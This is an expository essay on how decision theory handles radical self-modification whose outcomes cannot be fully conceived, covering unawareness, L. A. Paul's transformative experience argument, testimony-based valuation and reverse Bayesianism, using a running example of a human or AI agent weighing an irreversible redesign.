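# Rational choice about radical self-modification when outcomes cannot be fully conceived

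## The decision and the concepts it needs

Radical self-modification is a deliberate change that an agent makes to its own abilities, beliefs, values or way of deciding, so large that it cannot fully describe the result beforehand. The agent may be a person or a machine. It may alter itself or design a successor, a new agent that will act after it or in its place. In milder cases, such as learning a language, giving up drinking or training oneself to be patient, people know roughly what they will get. Radical cases are a problem for decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should combine into choices, because its standard methods begin with a list of everything that might happen, and an agent that cannot fully picture what it will become is poorly placed to write that list.

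Deep brain stimulation, in which surgically implanted electrodes send current into the brain, is a human example. It usually treats conditions such as Parkinson's disease, but it might one day sharpen the thinking of healthy people. Tubig and Klein, in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, ask whether such an enhancement would be a transformative experience, one that teaches a person something she could learn in no other way and also changes what she cares about. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a review of 36 papers, found reports of altered personality and, in a few papers, of altered preferences or thinking, particularly among people whose stimulation runs continuously. One patient developed shopping compulsions and later called them "ridiculous". These patients, though, wanted relief from an illness and could describe what had happened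 to them in familiar words.

The argument that a much larger enhancement would be beyond our ability to describe rests on analogy. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* cites one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which we try to imagine the difference between a beetle's experience and a human's, and then an enhanced human who stands to us as we stand to the beetle. The analogy depends on the assumption that the gap would be that wide. A drug that added an hour of concentration to the day would create a far smaller one.

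Suppose an AI system is designing its successor and chooses the successor's architecture, training data and training objective. The system may be able to forecast that the successor will work faster and do better on every test now in use. But if the successor comes to classify things using concepts the first system lacks, the forecast will omit any behaviour that depends on those concepts.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) presents a simple formal model of a machine in a related position, although the paper is about exploration, not redesign. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and reward, starts with a set of known states that may not include every state there is. When an action takes the agent to a state outside the set, that state is added. For such an agent, being unaware of a state just means that the state is missing from the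 set it uses to plan.

### Acts, states, outcomes and expected utility

The standard way to lay out a decision is in a small table. The example below, about going for a walk, comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), with invented numbers.

| | No rain (probability 0.7) | Rain (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Stroll without umbrella | very comfortable stroll: 10 | miserable wet stroll: 0 |
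| Stroll with umbrella | comfortable stroll: 8 | comfortable stroll: 8 |

The rows are acts, the things the agent can choose. The columns are states, features of the world that the agent does not control and is unsure about; a set of states is an event. Each cell holds an outcome with its value to the agent. Expected utility is the sum of the values of an act's outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

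U(f) = P(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + … + P(sₙ) × u(f(sₙ))

Here f is the act, f(s₁) is the outcome it leads to in state s₁, u is the value of an outcome and P is the probability of a state. Going without the umbrella has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected value of 8, so the walker takes it. If the chance of rain were below 0.2, she would leave it at home.

The values are less arbitrary than they look. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in 1944, derived them from choices between lotteries. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam may be indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's value is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and the unit of the scale can be chosen freely, so only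 the relative sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful. An outcome with value 80 is therefore not "twice as good" as one with value 40.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that an agent chooses as if maximising expected utility whenever her preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two options. Her preferences are not circular. Her preference between two gambles does not depend on what they have in common. And for any bad outcome, there is some chance of it small enough that she would accept it in exchange for an improvement in the rest of the gamble. Each condition has critics, and the last is hardest to defend when the bad outcome is a catastrophe.

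In that theory, the probabilities are given, as they are in roulette. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to do without this assumption by deriving an agent's own probabilities from her preferences. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that Savage still took the states and outcomes as given. They think the natural next step is to use the agent's own list of states and outcomes, even if it is incomplete.

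### Three kinds of ignorance

A walker who does not know whether it will rain still has a complete decision table. The only thing she does not know is which column is true, and expected utility theory is designed to handle that kind of uncertainty.

Suppose instead that she trusts no single figure for the chance of rain and can say only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The table still has all its columns, but she no longer has precise probabilities for them. Walking without the umbrella now has an expected utility between 6 and 9, while walking with it stays at 8, so the calculation no longer ranks the two. Many philosophers represent this state of mind with a set of probability functions instead of a single one, and they disagree about how to choose when the functions in the set rank the options differently.

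Unawareness means failing to conceive of a possibility at all, and it leaves columns out of a decision table. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who wonders whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. Her table has one column for the moth eating the cactus and one for it not eating the cactus. It has no column for the moth turning to native plants and becoming a pest itself, so she cannot assign that possibility any probability, sharp or vague. The real moth did destroy the cactus in Australia in the 1920s, but other pest controls that Australians introduced ended worse, so this success is little evidence that the conservationist's list was complete.

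Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that standard, absent-mindedness is a form of unawareness, and so was early industrialists' ignorance that their factories might warm the planet. This broad definition suits a general theory of choice, but in decisions about self-modification the two kinds of unawareness need different remedies. A checklist or a colleague's reminder can correct absent-mindedness but will do little for an agent who lacks the concepts to describe the outcome.

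Philosophers disagree about what kind of decision problem life-changing choices pose. The standard example is becoming a parent, which L. A. Paul used to argue that some choices lie beyond rational planning. Some of her critics assumed that the prospective parent only lacks precise probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, reply that lacking precise probabilities is too mild a problem to explain what is unusual about the case. On their account, she cannot say what the possible experiences are, let alone which of them she will have. They argue by elimination, so their argument could fail if there is an alternative they did not consider. They also grant that their diagnosis fits any sufficiently novel action. That generality is an advantage when applying it to radical self-modification, because the unknown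 may lie in what the changed agent does as much as in how the change feels.

### Expansion, refinement and the catch-all

Awareness growth means coming to conceive of possibilities one had not considered before, and it takes two forms, expansion and refinement. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy has considered only whether her rent will go up. Then it occurs to her that the landlord might sell the flat. This is expansion, because the new possibility is incompatible with all the ones she had considered. Later she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates. This is refinement, because it divides possibilities she had already considered. "Buy, and rents rise" becomes two possibilities, one with a higher interest rate and one without.

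Someone considering brain stimulation might begin by listing three possible outcomes: her concentration gets better, stays the same or gets worse. She would refine the list if she realised that better concentration could come with or without her old pleasure in daydreaming. She would expand it if she discovered a way of attending to things that fits none of the three descriptions. The line between refining and expanding is not always firm. Discovering that the moth might become a pest refines the conservationist's list if she had never thought about pests, but expands it if she had taken for granted that the moth would not become one. The difference matters when she adjusts her probabilities.

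An agent who expects her awareness to grow can leave room for it. Steele and Stefánsson do this for the prospective parent with an extra column:

| | E₁ | … | Eₙ | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become parent (p) | p(E₁) | … | p(Eₙ) | p(??) |
| Continue childless (c) | c(E₁) | … | c(Eₙ) | c(??) |

The columns E₁ to Eₙ hold events rather than fully specified states, so any of them can later be split, which allows refinement. The "??" column holds the catch-all event "something I have not thought of", which allows expansion. With this column in place, an expansion is formally also a refinement, because each discovery divides "??" into the new possibility and whatever remains unthought of.

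If the catch-all event stands for every possibility missing from the agent's list, she can define it only by subtracting her list from the totality of possibilities, which she does not grasp. Steele and Stefánsson therefore use a "subjective catch-all", which stands only for the possibilities that the agent suspects she has left out. An agent with no such suspicion gets no "??" column. They add that people ordinarily reason with loose descriptions. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work, for example, may allow for "some unusual road incident" without specifying it. The comparison makes the catch-all somewhat less mysterious, but the cyclist could list many such incidents if asked, whereas an agent facing a radical redesign might be unable to list any possibilities.

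### Knowing that something is missing

To use a catch-all, an agent must believe that something is missing from her list but be unable to say what. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) explains why she can't: if she knew which possibilities she was neglecting, she could give them some probability and would then no longer be neglecting them.

Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, show that the two halves are compatible. Their example is a primary physician who sends a patient to an oncologist. The physician knows that the oncologist is aware of helpful things that he himself is unaware of, but he could not name any of them. In their logic, an agent explicitly knows a statement if he is aware of it and it is true in every situation he considers possible. An agent can therefore know that there is some fact he is unaware of without there being any particular fact that he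 knows he is unaware of.

The physician is certain that he is unaware of something. More often an agent only suspects this, and the logic could not model an agent who is unsure whether she is aware of everything. Halpern and Rêgo (2009) fixed this in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* by letting the language differ from one possible situation to another. The agent then cannot tell whether she is in a situation where her vocabulary covers everything there is to say or one where it falls short.

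She cannot tell by introspection whether she is missing something. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, proves this for an agent whose knowledge is always true and who also knows whatever follows from what she knows. KΩ is the region of possibilities that her knowledge covers, and ¬KΩ is the remainder. If she knew that she was in the remainder, that knowledge would have to lie inside ¬KΩ, because knowledge is true, and also inside KΩ, because everything she knows lies there. The two regions do not overlap, so she can never know that she is in the remainder. When she discovers something, she can learn that she was missing it before, but not whether she is still missing anything else.

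The theorem seems to conflict with the case of the physician, who does know of a present gap. He knows of it because there are oncologists, whereas Rathke's agent has only her own knowledge to go on. In practice, a reasonable probability that something is missing is enough for a decision. Steele and Stefánsson say this probability should be higher when a situation is novel, complex, or similar to earlier ones that brought surprises. They cite the scientists who first sent information between house-sized computers in the late 1960s, when hardly anyone foresaw pocket-sized ones. Radical self-modification is novel almost by definition, so it has few close precedents, and any estimate of the chance of surprise will rest on loose comparisons. The estimate should at least depend on the act, as it does in the model in *Unintended Consequences*, where each action has its own likelihood of producing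 something unforeseen. That feature suits a choice between leaving a mind alone and rebuilding it.

### The running case

An invented case combines these elements. An agent, human or artificial, can either stay as it is or go through with an irreversible redesign. Here, "irreversible" means that the agent could not undo the redesign, or could do so only through a sacrifice it would not or could not make.

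| Option | Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | life goes on as now | 1 | 50 |
| Redesign | the change works as hoped | 0.56 | 80 |
| Redesign | the change disappoints | 0.24 | 30 |
| Redesign | "??": an outcome the agent cannot describe | 0.20 | unknown |

The numbers are illustrative and don't represent any particular technology. The values are those the agent has now, before any change. The value of staying the same lies two fifths of the way from that of the disappointing result to that of the hoped-for one, so the agent would be indifferent between staying the same and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the hoped-for result and a 0.6 chance of the disappointing one. The redesign offers better odds of the hoped-for result relative to the disappointing one, but it also has a one-in-five chance of an outcome the agent can't describe. Its expected utility therefore has three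 terms, and the agent has a probability but no value for the third.

The case is simplified in two ways. The agent has an exact probability, 0.20, for an outcome it cannot describe, although a real agent would probably have only a range. Staying also has no catch-all, although a person who refuses the electrodes may still suffer an illness or a grief that changes her in ways she cannot now conceive, and an AI system that keeps its present design may encounter circumstances for which it has no concepts. In Steele and Stefánsson's table, the childless option also has an entry under "??".

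## Why such choices seem to defeat expected utility

In the running case, the agent has no value for the outcome it cannot describe. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues, at length in a 2014 book, that people often lack a value even for an outcome they can name, such as becoming a parent. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she applies this argument to having a first child and assumes, for simplicity, that the prospective parent can list every relevant outcome. The parent's decision table therefore has all its columns, but some of its cells have no values.

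### The argument from unknown value

Paul's target is the ordinary way of deciding, in which a couple picture life with a child, picture life without one, and choose the life they expect to prefer. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, restate her reasoning so that it applies to any new kind of experience:

1. Some decisions may lead to an experience of a kind the chooser has never had.
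2. She cannot know what such an experience is like until she has it.
3. If she does not know what an experience is like, she cannot rationally judge its value to her.
4. If she cannot judge the value of an outcome, she cannot rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to it.

If all four are true, there are decisions she cannot make rationally.

To support the claim about knowledge, Paul borrows a thought experiment from Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything science can teach about colour. When she first leaves the room, she still learns what it is like to see red. Paul adds that before leaving, Mary cannot tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Even if she knew it would frighten her, she would not know how intense the fear would be. She might guess the right value, but Paul counts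 that as luck because she had no evidence for the guess.

Choosing cautiously does not avoid the problem. The maximin rule, for example, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use it to choose the steak over the odd-sounding fish, because she has eaten decent steak and bad fish before. But if she has never tasted Vegemite or anything like it, she doesn't know how bad a disgusting taste of Vegemite would be, so she cannot compare it with toast and marmalade.

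Paul accepts that other considerations sometimes settle a choice. If Australia paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, a visitor could rationally take the money however the Vegemite tasted. But she thinks the experience of having a child may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. Her argument also applies to refusing, so it doesn't favor staying as one is. Someone who stays childless because she imagines that parenthood would make her miserable has no better grounds than someone who has a child because she expects it to make her happy.

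Dougherty and colleagues object that Paul's argument proves too much. Accepting a first date has some chance of leading to parenthood, and almost any decision has some chance of leading to a new kind of experience, so the argument would imply that hardly any choice is rational. Paul has since limited the argument to high-stakes decisions.

Villiger's survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), identifies three assumptions behind the argument: that the chooser deliberates using values and probabilities that really exist in her mind, that what an outcome is like matters to her choice, and that she has to imagine herself in an outcome to find out its value. Many economists reject the first assumption. They treat a utility function as a summary of an agent's preferences, so a prospective parent with consistent preferences is rational whether or not she chooses to have a child. This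 blocks the argument but is little use to someone who is still trying to decide. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, notes that on this view a person who has to justify her preferences can say nothing.

The assumption about experience may not hold for an AI system choosing a redesign, because the system might have no experiences or might not care about them. It could still be unable to assign a value to the result because it cannot foresee what the redesigned system would do, but Mary's ignorance of what red looks like would then be a poor model of its problem.

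### Becoming a vampire

Paul's best-known example is closer to radical self-modification. *Vampires and life decisions* (Oxford University Press, 2014) gives a short version, in which the reader has one chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would change her permanently. Vampires have new senses and immortal strength, sleep in coffins and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. All the reader's friends have already changed. In *The Transformative Experience*, the friends call it the best thing ever, but when the reader asks for details, they reply that she would have to become a vampire to know.

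The friends' enthusiasm raises a second difficulty because the bite changes the preferences by which a vampire judges the result. Dougherty and colleagues quote a passage from Paul's book about a vegetarian neighbour who was bitten against her will and now loves being a vampire. Her satisfaction is real, but the bite produced it, and her earlier self might have been horrified.

This difficulty would remain even if the chooser knew everything about the outcome. Pettigrew describes someone considering adoption who now values time with friends above time with family. He knows that he would reverse that ranking as a parent, so he should adopt according to his later values but not his present ones. Standard decision theory uses the chooser's present values and has no rule for the later ones. In the running case, the present agent assigns 80 to a successful redesign, but the redesigned agent might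 assign the same life 20 or 100. Philosophers have proposed rules for such conflicts, and Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, treats a person as a collective of selves with different values.

### Testimony and probability

Most of Paul's critics attack the claim that a person who does not know what an experience is like cannot judge its value. Dougherty and colleagues point out that people who have never been in labour or spent a year in solitary confinement can be confident that both are unpleasant. They also imagine a free fairground "Mystery Closet" that gives each visitor an experience almost nobody has had before. Thousands of past customers all say they greatly valued it, so a new visitor has excellent reason to go in despite having no idea what happens inside. When reports are mixed, people can adjust their confidence. If half of those who eat durian, a strong-smelling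 fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, someone who has never tried it should expect to be equally likely to react either way.

Paul answers that this is a strange way to make a personal decision. She cites surveys in which no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than people without children, although she grants the research is mixed. Suppose Sally has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of such figures. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings should count for nothing. Dougherty and colleagues reply that Sally has just changed her mind about what would satisfy her, as people do when they get new evidence. They seem right. They also say Paul has agreed in correspondence that it can be rational to trust the reports about the closet.

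Paul has a better answer for cases where the experience changes the people who report on it. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) writes that people seem very happy after a frontal lobotomy, and that this is no reason to have one. The claim about their happiness is doubtful, but the argument needs only an operation that causes the contentment its patients report. The Mystery Closet is persuasive because nothing in the story suggests that it changes customers' preferences. Becoming a vampire does change a person's preferences, so even unanimous praise from vampires shows only that they like being vampires.

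Pettigrew offers a more formal way to use testimony. An agent who does not know how much she would value an outcome can treat that value as one more unknown fact about the world, like tomorrow's weather. She divides the outcome according to the values it might have for her, and gives each a probability:

v = P(v₁) × v₁ + … + P(vₙ) × vₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are the possible values and v is the number she enters in her decision table. She does not need to describe the experience, because the possible values are just numbers. Pettigrew gives the example of a large survey in which 70% of respondents assign a high value to being a parent and 30% assign a low one. Someone who reads the survey and has no other evidence could be 70% confident that she would value being a parent highly.

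The same method would complete the table in the running case if other agents had been through the redesign. Suppose 70% of those who reached the undescribed outcome valued it at 70 and the rest valued it at −30. Its expected value is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × (−30) = 40. The describable outcomes contribute 0.56 × 80 + 0.24 × 30 = 52 to the redesign's expected utility, and the undescribed one adds 0.20 × 40 = 8. The total is 60, which is higher than the 50 for staying.

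Paul objects that such a choice would not be authentic. In a passage Pettigrew quotes, she says "we want to choose in a way that is true to ourselves", by which she means assessing the options from one's own point of view. Pettigrew replies that he consults other people to learn about himself. If he discovered that everyone in the survey differed drastically from him in all their other values, he would abandon the 70% figure, whereas someone simply following the majority would keep it. This answers the charge that he is deferring to others, but it doesn't resolve the lobotomy case, because an agent can predict her later values accurately and still see no reason to want them.

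Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, questions how Pettigrew measures the values. Pettigrew uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, a method that assumes risk has no value of its own. Mountaineers may value a climb partly because it is dangerous, and Randell thinks some transformative choices are similar. The objection is weaker for an agent that sees the risk of a redesign only as a drawback.

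### Imagination and discovery

Other critics say that people can imagine more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Amy Kind's argument that someone with a good imagination could imagine parenthood by scaling up from an afternoon of babysitting. *Familiar transformative experiences* (Randell 2023) explains Yuri Cath's version, which begins with memory. A father imagining life with a second child relies on incomplete, partly reconstructed memories of life with the first. If he can learn what to expect from that imperfect picture, Cath argues, people can also learn what to expect from a picture put together from similar experiences.

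Paul replies that an "epistemic wall" remains. She suggests telling a Vietnam veteran that you know what the war was like because you have seen a graphic film about it. She also says that becoming a parent would not be transformative for someone who has had experiences close enough to parenthood to know what it is like. This is consistent, but it means the argument covers fewer decisions. The two kinds of picture that Cath compares also differ, because the father can check his expectations against a real case, while someone imagining a wholly new experience cannot tell whether she has it right.

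The reply from imagination is weakest for radical changes. Cath does not extend it to a small group of them, such as gaining a new sense, and Villiger reports that defenders of imagination grant that becoming a vampire may be impossible to imagine. Kind, however, thinks a skilled enough imaginer might manage even these cases. Nomy Arpaly points out that people often fail to picture things because obvious details have not occurred to them, which gives some reason for optimism. If a giraffe drank coffee, for example, the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach. A patient planner could work out such details, but not ones that depend on a concept she lacks.

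Paul's solution is for the chooser to ask whether she wants to find out what life as a vampire is like, rather than whether it would be good. As Bykvist (2015) puts it in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, this discovery has value whether the experience itself is good or bad. The chooser can also rationally refuse because she prefers to keep the life and self she has.

Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted Paul's view that the value of discovery can settle such choices. If an unknown experience can be bad enough to outweigh money or duty, it can presumably outweigh the pleasure of finding out. It is also unclear what kind of value discovery has. If its value comes from the experience, the chooser cannot know it in advance. If it does not, Paul needs to explain why it can settle the choice when other values that don't depend on the experience cannot. Discovery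 also doesn't help someone choose between two transformations that both offer it. Curiosity is a good reason to try durian, where the worst result is a nasty taste, but an irreversible redesign could leave someone permanently worse off. The first objection therefore seems the most serious for such a redesign.

### Studies of transformative decisions

Psychologists have begun to study how people make these choices. In 2024, Shahar Hechtlinger and colleagues published *The psychology of life's most important decisions*, which the Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes as a conceptual paper. According to a summary on EurekAlert!, a science news service, they characterise such decisions by conflicting cues, changes in self-identity, uncertain experiential value, irreversibility and risk. The strategies they suggest include learning from other people's experiences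 and tallying, or counting the reasons on each side without weighting them. Tallying doesn't require the chooser to put a number on the unknown, but she has no reasons to count if she cannot describe the outcome. Siller, writing about the paper for the Max Planck Institute, said that the team was still running a large study to test the framework.

In *An investigation of big life decisions*, Camilleri surveyed 658 participants, who described their ten biggest past and future decisions and rated each one. He also sorted such decisions into 9 categories and 58 types. Such data can show which choices people regard as momentous and which they judge to have gone well, but not whether they valued the outcomes correctly beforehand, because that requires asking the same people before and after the choice.

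Mathony and Messerli's 2022 meta-analysis bears more directly on Paul's argument. According to Villiger, it found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that new experiences pose a special problem for imagination, though it does not show that people predict either kind well. The evidence is also limited to changes that people have already lived through. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers can rarely produce a transformative experience on demand. Psychedelic drugs are an exception, and laboratory studies of them have recorded both new knowledge and personal change.

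### When nobody has gone first

Suppose the agent in the running case would be the first to go through the redesign. Then nobody can tell the agent what it is like, and the agent has nobody to watch for signs of pleasure or distress.

Paul concedes that you could use decision theory if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you what values to assign. She dismisses the idea as science fiction, which is fair for humans. But software is easy to copy, so an AI system might be able to redesign a copy of itself and question it. The copy's report would be better evidence than a survey of strangers because the copy started out the same as the original. However, the redesign may have changed the copy's preferences, so the lobotomy objection would apply to its report as well.

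Without testimony from someone who has had the experience, an agent can still reason from similar cases. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that if Mary loves novelty and finds most sights beautiful, she can reasonably expect to enjoy red, because red is a new sight. But any change belongs to many kinds at once. Sarah Moss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, imagines that 50% of people who experience childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who does not know whether she will decline an epidural cannot rely on the 50% figure. Similarly, an agent's first redesign of itself could count as an upgrade, an experiment on a complex system or a change of values, and each kind may have a different success rate.

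Discovery has value even without witnesses, and a pioneer has the most to discover. But the agent would still have to weigh that value against a possible harm of unknown size, and it would have to survive the change in a form that could appreciate the discovery. If the agent is designing a successor, the successor will make the discovery instead.

Pettigrew's formula still applies, but there is no survey to supply the probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson treat transformation as a case of awareness growth, in which the agent may not know what the possibilities are. Dougherty and colleagues compare decisions based on such thin evidence to an example from Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. The agent may have to settle for a range of probabilities,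 like the walker who could say only that the chance of rain lay between two figures. If the range for the undescribed outcome is wide enough, the redesign's expected utility will run from below 50 to above it, and the agent will not be able to use the calculation to decide whether to stay as it is.

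## How probabilities should change when new possibilities appear

An agent that cannot yet decide may learn more before it has to choose. Suppose the agent in the running case, while still considering the redesign, thinks of a result that was not on its list. The redesigned agent might solve problems far better than the present one but no longer care which problems it solves. The agent can now describe something that "??" used to cover, and must give it a probability. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, at least one of the others has to fall.

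Conditionalisation, the usual Bayesian rule for learning, does not cover cases where new possibilities appear. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, illustrates this with a friend, Jan, whose politics you are unsure about. You think the probability that she is a liberal is 3/12, a centrist 2/12 and a conservative 7/12. If you learn that she is not a conservative, you delete that possibility and scale up the other two until they add up to 1. They become 3/5 and 2/5, still in the ratio three to two. But suppose you learn nothing about Jan and only acquire the concept of a leftist. You have no earlier probability that she is a leftist to scale up, so conditionalisation gives no answer.

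### Building the states

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø give the nearest thing to a standard answer. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, they derive a rule for such cases from conditions on an agent's choices.

In the walker's table, the states were kinds of weather. Karni and Vierø begin by constructing states from acts and consequences, so that each state specifies the consequence of every available act. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. If the acts are staying and redesigning, and the consequences are a good life and a poor one, then both acts lead to a good life in one state, both lead to a poor life in another, and only one act leads to a good life in each of the other two.

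When the agent discovers a third consequence, the aimless life, the number of states rises to 3 × 3 = 9:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | s₈ | s₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | good | poor | good | poor | aimless | aimless | good | poor | aimless |
| Redesign | good | good | poor | poor | good | poor | aimless | aimless | aimless |

The first four columns are the old states, and the other five are new. In three of the new ones, staying leads to the aimless life. The running case excluded that possibility by treating the outcome of staying as certain. Here the agent has to consider it, although it can assign those three states zero probability if it is sure they will not happen.

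Discovering a new act refines the list of states, whereas discovering a new consequence expands it. If the agent realises that it could first try the redesign on a copy of itself, there are now three acts and two consequences, and so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Each of the four old states has split in two, according to how the trial would turn out.

An agent can also discover that a familiar act can lead to a familiar consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but did not think that one could lead to the other. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the doctors already had the relevant states on their list but gave them a probability of zero. Similarly, an agent could know of a harm but wrongly rule out that a redesign could cause it.

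### From choices to a rule

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery. They add two conditions that connect its preferences at the two times.

The first is that the agent's attitude to known risks stays the same. If it preferred one lottery to another before the discovery, and both lotteries involve only old consequences, it still does. The values of the old consequences therefore do not change, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

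The second condition concerns pairs of acts that have the same results as each other in every new state and differ only in the old ones. The agent must rank such a pair as it did before the discovery. In the expected utility calculation, the new states add the same amount to both acts and cancel out. What remains is a sum over the old states, with unchanged values and possibly changed probabilities. If the agent's ranking is to stay the same for every such pair, the relative probabilities of the old states cannot change:

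P(s)/P(t) = P′(s)/P′(t)

Here s and t are any two old states that had positive probability, and P and P′ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery. The same rule holds when the agent discovers a link. When the agent discovers a new act, the old states split into groups of finer states, and the rule holds for those groups.

The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it reverses conditionalisation, which removes possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. When an agent adds new possibilities, reverse Bayesianism scales down the probabilities of the existing ones. If the agent later learned that none of the new states was true, conditionalisation would restore its original probabilities.

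In the running case, suppose the agent gives the aimless result a probability of 0.10 and keeps 0.15 for outcomes it still cannot describe. That leaves 0.75 for the two old outcomes. Their previous probabilities were 0.56 and 0.24, a ratio of seven to three. Keeping that ratio gives them 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 and 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225.

| Outcome of the redesign | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works as hoped | 0.56 | 0.525 |
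| Disappoints | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| Aimless result | not on the list | 0.10 |
| "??" | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Two bets illustrate the second condition. One pays 3 units of value if the redesign works as hoped, and the other pays 7 if it disappoints. Before the discovery, each bet was worth 1.68 to the agent (0.56 × 3 and 0.24 × 7). Afterwards, each is worth 1.575. Neither bet pays anything if the result is aimless, so the discovery gives the agent no reason to start preferring one to the other.

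The two old outcomes used to contribute 52 to the redesign's expected utility. They now contribute 0.525 × 80 + 0.225 × 30 = 48.75, which is less than the 50 for staying. The redesign therefore has the higher expected utility only if the aimless result and the undescribed ones together add more than 1.25, and the rule does not determine the utility of either.

The rule also doesn't settle how probable the aimless result is. The agent could just as well have given it 0.40 and kept 0.10 for the undescribed outcomes. The old outcomes would then have fallen to 0.35 and 0.15, still in the ratio seven to three, and their contribution would have fallen to 32.5. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine this probability, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's first probabilities either. That is a fair defence of their theory against its rival, but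 an agent that has to choose still needs a probability for the aimless result.

In the original model, a discovery that adds possibilities never removes any. Karni and Vierø relaxed this assumption with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey in 2020. *Reverse Bayesianism*, an experimental paper with the same main title by Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), explains that the newer model allows the probability of old states to drop to zero after a discovery. Suppose that while working out how the aimless result could happen, the agent sees that the disappointing one is impossible. The ratio of seven to three then no longer holds, and only the ratios among surviving states can stay the same. This makes the theory more realistic, but the agent must work out what a discovery rules out before applying the rule.

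### Counterexamples

The philosopher Anna Mahtani published a counterexample in 2021, which Pettigrew retells. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so you give each a probability of 1/2. You also give 1/2 to "a tenant is singing", since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you apply the rule to all three descriptions, the landlord must stay as likely as Bob and as likely as "a tenant". Bob is then as likely as "a tenant", so the other tenant must have a probability of zero.

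The problem arises because "a tenant" now covers more people than it did. Karni and Vierø could answer that their rule applies to fully specified states, not loose descriptions. But you would then have to decide what kind of discovery you have made, and the landlord's probability depends on that choice. If you add the other tenant to a list that already contained the landlord and Bob, those two stay equal, and you might end up with 1/3 for each of the three. If the discovery splits "a tenant" in two, the landlord keeps 1/2, and Bob and the other tenant share the rest.

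Sometimes other knowledge determines how the probabilities should change. In another of Mahtani's cases, which Steele and Stefánsson quote, you are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you assume that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to the lion. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The coin is still fair, so heads stays at 1/2, and the probability you give to Stonehenge comes entirely out of the lion's 1/2, which makes the lion less likely than heads.

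An agent facing an unprecedented redesign has no known chances to rely on, as it would with a fair coin. If the aimless result counts as a new outcome, the probability of the hoped-for result falls to 0.525. If it counts as a kind of disappointment that the agent had not distinguished before, the hoped-for result stays at 0.56, and the agent divides the 0.24 for disappointment between the aimless result and the other kinds. Both descriptions seem reasonable, but they give different expected utilities.

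Steele and Stefánsson raise a different problem, which is that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose your partner tells you she will be working late, but you then see her go into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair, not just a warm friendship. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you hadn't considered. The party would explain both the visit and the lie, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to a warm friendship. But if you had thought an affair nine times as likely, reverse Bayesianism would require you to keep that ratio.

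Refinements can have the same effect. In another of their examples, you know that the local cinema is showing a film in French or German, and you wonder whether it is a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the difficulty of the language will matter to you. The owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably simple, and you associate simple language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely than before, although you have only divided the old possibilities more finely.

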